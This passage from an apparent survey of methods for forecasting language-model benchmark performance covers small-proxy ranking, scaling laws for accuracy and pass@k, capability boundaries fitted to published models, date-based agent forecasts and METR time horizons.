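Most later work on the DataDecide models has tried to improve the small-scale measurement. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) have a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each question, then measure how well the small model predicts that text. They give more weight to words to which the stronger model assigned a high probability. With models of under 100 million parameters, this method ranked an average of 80.8% of the recipe pairs correctly across two benchmarks. Simpler measures, including the probability of the correct answer, needed 100 to 733 times as much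 compute to reach the same decision accuracy.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on all ten benchmarks. Its best measure is how often the next token of a stronger model's written solution is among the small model's five most likely predictions, with common tokens counting more. This measure ranked more than 85% of the pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, roughly what it takes to train one 4-million-parameter model. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed about 10,000 times as much compute.

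However, they picked this measure from a library of 80 after seeing the results, which makes it look better than it would on new recipes. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 existing models on six reasoning benchmarks, suggests how large this effect can be. The best single measure chosen using all the results had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the true scores, compared with 0.54 when they chose the measure on some benchmarks and tested it on others.

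Both of these methods still rank recipes at a single scale, so a crossover would make their predictions wrong as well. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, October 2026) instead pools information across recipes as well as sizes. Li and Liu used TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables of numbers. They gave it the records of DataDecide models with up to 530 million parameters, including the name of each recipe, and used it to predict the results at 750 million and 1 billion. TabPFN assumes no fixed formula for how each recipe improves with scale, and it can draw on results from the other 24 recipes, whereas a separate trend for each recipe uses only that recipe's runs.

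TabPFN's average error in the predicted loss was 0.018, compared with 0.110 for the five-constant surface. Most of that difference arises because Li and Liu fitted one surface to all the recipes together, with no input to distinguish them. When they withheld the recipe names from TabPFN, its error rose to 0.112. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, is a fairer comparison because it was also given the recipes, and its error was 0.020. Forecasting with TabPFN also takes more compute than ranking, since training one model of each size up to 530 million parameters uses about 35% of the target's compute for each recipe. It requires earlier runs on every recipe being compared, so it cannot be used to assess a new recipe from its description.

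On the ten-benchmark average, TabPFN's error was 0.8 percentage points at 750 million parameters but 2.5 at 1 billion, where its predictions were too low by 2.4 points on average. Because nearly all the predictions at 1 billion were too low, the error need not change which recipe ranks first, but it matters to anyone who wants the score itself. The likely cause is that many of the scores TabPFN had to predict were higher than any in the records it learned from, as were 84% of the 1-billion-parameter results in an earlier version of the test.

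## Predicting benchmark scores of larger models

A developer deciding whether to train a large model needs a forecast of its score, but benchmark accuracy rarely improves at a steady rate as compute grows.

### Floors, ceilings and sudden changes

The constructed example in the first section can show the difficulty. Suppose that its models take a test with four answer choices per question, and that accuracy depends on the loss L through an S-shaped curve:

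accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 2.1)))

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.000 | 25.0% |
| 10^19 | 2.650 | 25.3% |
| 10^20 | 2.401 | 28.5% |
| 10^21 | 2.226 | 41.6% |
| 10^22 | 2.101 | 62.2% |
| 10^23 | 2.013 | 77.8% |
| 10^24 | 1.951 | 86.2% |

As before, the forecaster has only the four smallest models. The loss falls from each model to the next, but the two smallest models do no better than guessing. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the forecaster can learn almost nothing about progress from these two scores. Using the last measurement as the forecast for 10^24 FLOP overestimated the loss by 14%, and it underestimates accuracy by 45 points. No measured model scores above 42%, so the forecaster also cannot tell whether accuracy will level off at 100% or lower. Some benchmarks have ambiguous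 or mislabelled questions, which would keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Researchers call an ability emergent if models below a certain size show no sign of it and larger ones do. A test's scoring can produce this pattern. If an answer is ten tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 scores about 11%, and one with probability 0.95 scores about 60%. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that changing the metric removes the sudden rise on some tasks but not others, so scoring probably does not explain every case.

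Performance can also decline as models grow (inverse scaling), or decline and then recover. A formula that can only rise cannot predict either pattern.

### One step or two

Most forecasters use the two-step method that Magnusson and colleagues tried on data recipes, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The second step uses an S-shaped curve like the one above, with four constants: the score from guessing, the gap between that score and the ceiling, the loss at the midpoint and the steepness. The loss is informative even for models that score no better than chance, and any model with a known loss and score can help fit the second curve. But an error in the predicted loss leads to an error in the predicted score. In the example, a loss forecast for 10^24 FLOP that is 0.05 nats too high, an error of less than 3%, lowers the predicted accuracy from 86% to 80%.

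The direct method leaves the loss out. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a law with two constants:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy and C is training compute. Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, using Q' = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), where Q_random is the accuracy expected from guessing. The law is that −log Q' is proportional to C^(−α), which gives an S-shaped curve for Q' when compute is on a logarithmic axis. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log Q', which is the same as taking the square root of Q'. A rescaled score of 6% then rises to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases in compute.

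In the constructed example, fitting this law to the runs at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP gives a forecast of 88% at 10^24, close to the true 86%, even though the scores came from a different formula. But if the score of 28.5% were one standard error too high or too low, the forecast would be 83% or 92%. Krajewski and colleagues reduce this sensitivity to noise by fitting only runs that score at least 5 points above chance. Only one of the four runs in the example would qualify, which is too few to fit the law.

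### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI used a direct law for a well-known early forecast, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The law was

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

with the average taken over the problems. The report calls the forecast successful and says that it used models trained with "at most 1,000× less compute". Read literally, this is the gap to the smallest of those models, but Krajewski and colleagues describe it as a forecast from a thousandth of the compute.

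The forecast covered only a subset of HumanEval. The choice of problems matters with this formula because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single problem that a small model never solves would make the average meaningless. OpenAI also warned that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale.

Meta predicted Llama 3's benchmark accuracy in two steps, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first related training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, a loss measured on the benchmark itself instead of on general text. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The largest Llama 3 model used more than a thousand times as much compute as most of Meta's small runs. For the second step, Meta added Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs. This shortened the extrapolation, but the Llama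 2 models were trained on a different data mix with a different tokenizer, so the method assumes that a given log-likelihood corresponds to the same accuracy in both generations.

Each company was forecasting a single model, which says little about how often such forecasts work. Later studies tested the methods on many benchmarks.

### Tests of the two methods

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, from school science questions to mathematics and programming. They fitted their law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law with one break and six constants.

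The simple law's lead is narrow. Each law was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, but the broken law had a higher average error because some of its errors were larger. Both had their largest error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the simple law was off by 5.6 points and the broken law by 8.1.

A further comparison, with slightly different averages, included two-step methods that converted the loss with either a straight line or an S-shaped curve.

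| Method | Typical error on the fitted runs (points) | Average error on the larger runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Direct, broken power law | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The broken law fitted the runs best, but its forecasts were less accurate than the simple law's, so the extra constants probably captured some noise. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor two-step forecasts to the second step amplifying errors from the first. But the two-step methods also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so their curves may simply have had the wrong shape.

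Earlier results point to the second step as the weak one. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three datasets. They forecast the error rate, the share of wrong answers, with

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Their target had 6.9 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs behind the forecast together. For the error rate averaged over 17 tasks, the forecast was off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true value on the three datasets. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag they were off by 26% to 82%, and on ARC Easy by 5% to 29%. An average can be predictable when its parts are not, because misses in opposite directions cancel.

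The largest model used in this forecast had 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues left it out of the second step, the smallest of the three errors rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The largest remaining model had 411 million parameters, so the compute gap to the target widened from about 24-fold to about 280-fold. The first step, the loss forecast, had never used the 1.4-billion-parameter model and was still within 0.7%, so in this case it extrapolated accurately across a larger compute gap than the second step did.

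Neither method is better on every benchmark. Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy along the training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On ARC Challenge, a fit based on loss had a typical error of 13 points, while an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training steps had a typical error of 7. On ARC Easy, its easier companion, the loss-based fit was off by 0.1 points and the S-shaped curve by 3.6.

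### How many tasks improve predictably

Gadre and colleagues chose 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues sorted all 46 by the shape of their trend. They called a task predictable if performance was close to linear in a suitable transformation of the loss. By this definition, 18 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, rose suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or had no trend.

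Gadre and colleagues' filter did not guarantee a regular trend. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was among their 17 tasks, but its scores changed direction as the loss fell.

The trends also depended on the experimental setting. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre and colleagues and the DataDecide project had used. CommonsenseQA scores were irregular in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean trend in the DataDecide models. The studies differed in model architecture and question format, and Gadre and colleagues had offered fewer answer choices on this test. BoolQ scores showed a trend in the earlier experiments but not in DataDecide, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. A flat line can therefore reflect the choice of models rather than the task.

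The text used to measure the loss also made a difference. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. A curve from loss to accuracy is therefore specific to a combination of training data, validation text and task, and a forecaster who applies it to new models has to check that it still holds.

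### Pass rates for generated answers

Mathematics and programming benchmarks usually require a model to produce an answer, not just recognize one as in a multiple-choice test, and researchers often let the model try several times. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. If a model solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts, its pass@1 for that problem is 1% and its pass@100 is 63%. Using a large k can therefore reveal progress in small models that would otherwise score close to zero.

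Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how far pass@k can be extrapolated. They used Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight checkpoints per size, and gave each checkpoint 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their direct law adds a floor to the one that OpenAI had used:

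−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

All three constants change with k. The researchers fitted the law to checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted the performance of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, and repeated this with increasingly high limits. On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when the largest fitted checkpoint was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. For k = 10,000 attempts, it had to be within about one and a half orders of magnitude.

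"Reliable" here means a relative error of about 10% in −log(pass@k) for 1 and 100 attempts. The resulting error in the pass rate depends on the rate itself. If the true pass rate is 50%, the forecast is between 47% and 54%. If it is 2%, the forecast is between 1.4% and 3%, an error of at most about one percentage point but up to half the true rate.

The fitted floor, E, also shows that such a law is closely tied to one way of training. For a single attempt on GSM8K, E was about 2, so by the fit no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or about 14%. The largest models of Krajewski and colleagues scored roughly 58% on the same test, judging by the ratio of their absolute to relative errors. These models had at most 17 billion parameters, but mathematics made up a tenth of their training data. The apparent limit therefore came from the Pythia models and their data, or from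 an error in the fit. With about 100 attempts, the fitted floor on GSM8K disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried two other predictors. A law that treated model size and data separately matched the checkpoints it was fitted to more closely, but predicted the largest model no better overall. A law based on the likelihood a model assigns to reference solutions had more stable constants on GSM8K, and these barely changed even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Its forecast errors were still similar to those of the other two laws. Forecasting with it also requires predicting that likelihood first, because nobody can measure it before the model exists.

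### Why the results differ

The 39% share and the average error of 2 points measure different things. Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of trends rather than measuring forecast errors. They also counted a sudden rise as irregular, although an S-shaped curve may extrapolate it well once the rise has begun. Krajewski and colleagues used larger models and a data mix that included code and mathematics, and they left out scores near chance. When they trained on C4 alone, only eight of their twelve benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance, so the change of training data excluded a third of the tasks regardless of which formula was used.

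The choice of metric also affects how accurate a forecast appears. An average over 17 tasks can hide errors that matter to a forecaster interested in only one of them. On GSM8K, two results that look different are close once both are expressed in percentage points. At a score of 58%, a 10% error in −log(pass@1) is about 3 points, while Krajewski and colleagues missed by 5.6 points.

Much of the remaining difference in error is explained by how far the forecasts extrapolate in compute. The smallest errors came from forecasts that extrapolated by a factor of 7, or about 20 for an average of tasks. Errors grew sharply in one experiment when the gap reached 280-fold, and in another when it exceeded about 100-fold. These are only two experiments, and the limit probably differs between tasks. But a forecaster who claims good accuracy on one benchmark over a factor of a thousand, as in the GPT-4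 forecast, needs evidence from that benchmark over a similar range.

### Learning the shape from other models

Since no single formula fits every task, some researchers train a flexible model on earlier training runs to learn how scores usually develop. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, NeuNeu, a small neural network with 19.5 million parameters. It takes as input a language model's accuracies so far on a task, the amounts of compute between those measurements, and the probabilities that the language model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of validation text. It then predicts a range of likely accuracies after a chosen amount of further training.

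Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, covering 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. With 66 tasks per run, this gave 9,504 accuracy curves. They gave it the first 20% of new runs and had it predict the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic (S-shaped) curves that predict accuracy from loss. About 78% of the true scores fell inside its 80% ranges, so its uncertainty estimates were nearly right.

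Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the advantage of the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu's advantage, which appears to matter more, was that it used the target run's own early scores, while the logistic curves kept the constants fitted to the earlier runs. A version of NeuNeu that used only past accuracies, without the token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement, so much of the gain may come from information about where the target run started. The main comparison did not include the simplest method that uses this information, which is to carry the last observed accuracy forward.

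NeuNeu relies on new curves resembling those in its training collection, rather than on a formula. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it had the lowest error on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the largest model it had learned from, and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has a different architecture. It also predicted scores on 13 tasks withheld from its training more accurately than logistic curves fitted to those same tasks. But each forecast began after a fifth of the large model's training, so it extrapolated that run's compute by at most a factor of five. Such forecasts could help a developer decide whether to stop a run early, but they don't cover models whose training hasn't started.

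Gaussian processes can predict a model's loss curve before the model is trained. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, in which values at nearby points tend to be similar. Measurements narrow the distribution to curves that pass near them. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) applied this to the loss curves of 30 small language models, which covered every combination of five widths and six depths. They assumed that all the curves vary around a shared average curve, that models of the same width form a group, and that the groups are related. The method can use the measured curves to predict the whole curve for an untrained combination of width and depth, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

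In the test closest to extrapolation, Schram and colleagues held out the largest models. Their method's average error was 0.12 nats, compared with 0.18 for another Gaussian-process method. At the greatest depth, going from the second-largest width to the largest lowered the final loss by 0.11 nats, so the error was about as large as the improvement a forecaster would want to predict. However, the error is averaged over the whole curve, including the steep early part. The average error fell to 0.08 nats when they grouped the models by depth instead of width.

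The method saved little compute in this test, because the measured runs had used 85% of the compute of the full grid. With a different selection of models that used only 21%, the slope of the resulting scaling law was about a quarter too shallow (−0.043 instead of −0.056). The flexible method filled in missing runs, but extrapolating beyond the grid still relied on this law, a power law without a floor that was fitted to the measured and predicted curves together.

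Schram and colleagues predicted translation quality rather than benchmark accuracy. In one experiment, they used the full curves of models with 175 and 615 million parameters to predict how a 1.2-billion-parameter model would improve with more training data. They also used the first part of the largest model's own curve, so, as with NeuNeu, they could make this forecast only after that model had started training.

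## What score a given training budget can buy

Most of the forecasts in the previous section came from researchers who trained their own models and used the same method at every size. Few organisations can afford such experiments at large scale, but anyone can look up the benchmark scores of released models. A forecaster can fit a curve to those scores and read off the score that other developers have reached with a given amount of compute.

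### What else changes along with compute

Published models differ in training text, architecture and settings as well as compute. Most have also gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions or work through problems. Later models usually have both larger budgets and better methods, so a curve of score against compute mixes the two effects.

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, that each year of better methods adds another 5, and that the largest new models use ten times as much compute every two years. A line through the published scores then rises 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, because it includes the 10 points from two years of better methods. The line is right only for a developer whose compute and methods both improve at these rates. A developer who uses ten times as much compute tomorrow gains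 only 10 points, and one who repeats today's training budget in two years gains 10 points where the line predicts none.

Compute figures are often missing. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 selected models. All 35 models with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including all those from 2026. Developers decide what to disclose, so forecasters cannot treat the gaps as random. A curve fitted to the remaining models mostly describes open models and older closed ones.

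### The 98th percentile of published models

In February 2026, Zhang, Jin and colleagues proposed a way to use such data without assuming that compute alone determines a model's score, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 5,000 open models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each model, they recorded the score after post-training and the estimated compute used to train its base model. They then estimated a capability boundary for each level of compute, which is the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed.

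They estimated it by quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalises a curve equally for passing above or below a data point, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. Quantile regression uses an unequal penalty, called the pinball loss. For the 98th percentile, the penalty is 0.98 per unit of distance for a model above the curve and 0.02 for a model below it. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.98 per unit for every model above it and adds 0.02 per unit for every model below. The total stops falling when 2% of the models are above the curve.

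The highest score, though simpler to use, tends to rise with the number of attempts. In the earliest data, developers had built 167 models on Llama 3 8B and only 26 on Llama 3 70B, so the smaller model had more chances of a lucky result. A single outlier can also set the maximum. Benchmaxx, built on a one-billion-parameter Llama base, scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next-best model on the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked test questions as possible explanations for such spikes.

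### Four ways to draw the boundary

The researchers compared four estimators, which cover most of the range from separate estimates to a fixed formula:

- One constant for all models, which ignores compute.
- A separate constant for each bin of similar compute. The bins hold roughly equal numbers of models, and models with the same compute always share a bin.
- A monotone spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can never fall as compute rises.
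- A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve with four constants from the previous section, here rising with the logarithm of compute.

To test them, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three lasted three months each, up to March 2025. For six benchmarks, they fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and scored it on the next. Calibration error is the gap between 98% and the share of models at or below the boundary, measured separately within ranges of compute.

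| Estimator | Pinball loss, fitted period (×10^−3) | Pinball loss, next period (×10^−3) | Calibration error, fitted period (×10^−2) | Calibration error, next period (×10^−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.12 | 3.60 |
| Constant per bin | 4.01 | 5.00 | 1.66 | 2.81 |
| Monotone spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 1.83 | 2.41 |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 1.84 | 2.21 |

Within the fitted period, the bins did slightly better than the sigmoid on both measures. On the next period's models, the bins did slightly worse, presumably because their separate constants had partly fit patterns specific to the earlier period. The sigmoid and the spline had nearly the same pinball loss, and the sigmoid had the lower calibration error.

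Even a perfect boundary has a positive pinball loss: if models score 20 points below it on average, the loss is about 0.02 × 0.20, or 4 × 10^−3. Most of each pinball loss in the table therefore comes from the ordinary spread of models, and the differences between estimators are small by comparison. Calibration error can be low even for an uninformative boundary. A boundary drawn at 100% accuracy for every model would cover all of them and miss the 98% target by only 2 points, which is less than the sigmoid's 2.21. But its pinball loss would be high, at about 12 × 10^−3 if the models averaged 40%. The case for the sigmoid therefore depends on it doing well on both measures.

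The data also contain less information about compute than the number of models suggests. In the first period, only ten base models had at least ten descendants each, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B accounted for 69% of the ten models' descendants. Hundreds of scores at those two levels of compute can make the estimate of the boundary precise there, but they add little information about its shape elsewhere.

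Zhang and colleagues scored the estimators only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlapped, to avoid extrapolation. The table therefore tests whether a boundary still holds for the next three months' models, but not how well it predicts scores at untried levels of compute. Beyond the largest model, the bins would repeat their last constant while the sigmoid would keep rising towards its fitted ceiling, and the comparison does not show which would be more accurate.

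The boundary gives usable estimates for budgets inside the measured range. At 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of what Llama 3 70B used, the sigmoids fitted to all dates together put the attainable score at 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on MATH Level 5 (a set of hard mathematics problems). Researchers can also use a fixed formula to work out which models would narrow the uncertainty most if tested. Selecting models this way recovered nearly the same boundaries at about 20% of the testing cost.

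### Why the mathematics boundary kept moving

On four of the six benchmarks, coverage in the next period stayed within 2 points of the target. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where more new models than expected exceeded the old boundary in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval. The shift in mathematics continued after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. When Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, the best results on most tasks were still below the old boundaries, but several models exceeded the mathematics boundary, mainly at high compute.

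Post-training probably explains much of the movement. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so better post-training had more room to raise scores on those two. The horizontal axis counts only the compute used to train the base model, so it leaves out post-training.

A second fit, to model size and release date, estimates how far the boundary moved over time. For models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. These figures are uncertain because they come from the ends of a fitted time trend. Training a model of this size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. At that budget, the boundary that pools all dates is 56% on MMLU-Pro, close to the second fit's latest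 figure, and 54% on MATH Level 5, which is 40 points too low if the second fit is right.

A forecast based on compute alone applies only to the period its data come from. If methods improve afterwards, it underestimates the score achievable with a given budget and overestimates the budget needed for a given score. Adding more models from the same period would not correct this, so the error behaves like specification bias, with time as the missing variable.

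Leaked test questions could also raise a boundary. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 90 models by checking whether those released after the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, did better on it than their scores on another mathematics test would predict. The difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The check could detect only leaks specific to the competition, so it provides little evidence about leaks from MATH, whose problems had been public for years.

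### From release date to benchmark score

If methods improve steadily, a forecaster can use release date instead of compute as the input. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared the two in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025). They wanted to predict the best score available at a given time, so they fitted their trends only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten or, when the input was compute, that no model with less compute had beaten.

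They tried six ways of predicting the benchmark score, each ending in a sigmoid. Two predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, used in place of the loss, and then predicted the score from that. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

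Pimpale and colleagues converted each model's training compute into the smallest amount that would reach the same loss on the Chinchilla surface, because developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal. With the refitted constants given earlier, the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Llama 3 8B would count as about 1.3 × 10^23. Any error in the Chinchilla surface carries over into the forecast.

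The backtest used 38 open models, divided by release date into four equal groups. Each route was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
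|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Dates did better than compute on both indirect routes because, among frontier models, a later date reflects both larger budgets and better methods. In a separate test on all the models, strong and weak, date was the worst predictor of a score, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute, because small models appear all the time.

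The backtest was small, with few frontier models in each group and some groups spanning only two months. Some scores were also odd in ways no curve could predict. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 1% on MATH Level 5 while its predecessor scored 38%, probably because the scoring program failed to recognise the newer model's answers.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from date through Elo because frontier models usually have a public rating but not a known compute budget. They applied it to three tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and Cybench has tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts.

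An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The team therefore made a low forecast for simple scaffolds and a high forecast for the best available. They made only one forecast for RE-Bench because it lacked results from optimised scaffolds.

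Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reported by the end of 2025. It also evaluates how accurately 421 survey respondents, many of them early in their AI careers, had predicted those scores.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
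| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The best RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was clearly too low. Its median date for matching experts was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models matched experts near the early end of that interval.

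These errors are smaller than those from assuming no progress. When the survey opened, the best scores were 35% on Cybench and about 0.6 on RE-Bench, so forecasting no change would have missed by 47 points and about 0.5. On SWE-benchVerified, even using o3's announced score of 71.7% as the forecast would have been slightly less accurate than the fitted curve.

The curve was extrapolated far beyond its data, in which the newest model dated from December 2024 and none had scored above 20% on Cybench with the simple scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that few people had yet tried to get the best performance out of models on Cybench, and that their method didn't account for the new practice of letting models reason for longer before answering. Both would make a forecast too low. The survey's respondents forecast RE-Bench much more accurately, and some of those with high forecasts expected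 reasoning models to do well on such tasks.

The low forecasts are harder to check because few published results use a comparable scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites one that comes close, a score of 59.9% for GPT-5 Mini with command-line access as its only tool. That exceeds the 54% forecast for the frontier, even though GPT-5 Mini was not OpenAI's strongest model.

### A defective yardstick

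The apparent overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect flaws in the benchmark. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests required function names or features that the problem descriptions didn't mention.

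That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions to all of them failed, a model that submitted only correct solutions could score at most about 84%, below the 87% forecast. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%. The 84% limit is uncertain, because Epoch AI had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty and counted 87% as solved by at least one model.

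Some of those solutions may have come from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible, and that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes. Defective tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so the 6-point miss does not show that the forecast was wrong about programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, a month before the high forecast's date for reaching 90%.

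Other forecasters overestimated it too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score was 74.5%. The group, grading its own work, estimated that progress across all its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as expected, or 75% if every prediction is given equal weight.

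The same review shows why forecasting from compute is difficult. The AI Futures Project guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If so, a boundary based on pre-training compute would have predicted little further progress that year. But on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% between the survey and the end of 2025. A trend in scores by release date can capture such a rise if better methods keep arriving at their past rate.

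## How long a task can AI complete: METR's time horizons

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a trend in scores has to flatten even if models keep improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure based on task length instead in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's chart of horizons against release dates shows roughly exponential growth, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

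The chart combines two parametric fits. METR first fits a curve of success against task length to each model separately and reads the model's horizon off that curve. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, and the slope of this line gives the doubling time of the horizons. An error in either fit does not necessarily make the other wrong.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

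The task suite that METR adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it, or an expert's estimate if METR has no usable times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the lengths are estimates. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

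In a research note of March 2026, METR gives the curve as a logistic function of log task length, which simplifies to

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives a second, stricter measure:

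80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

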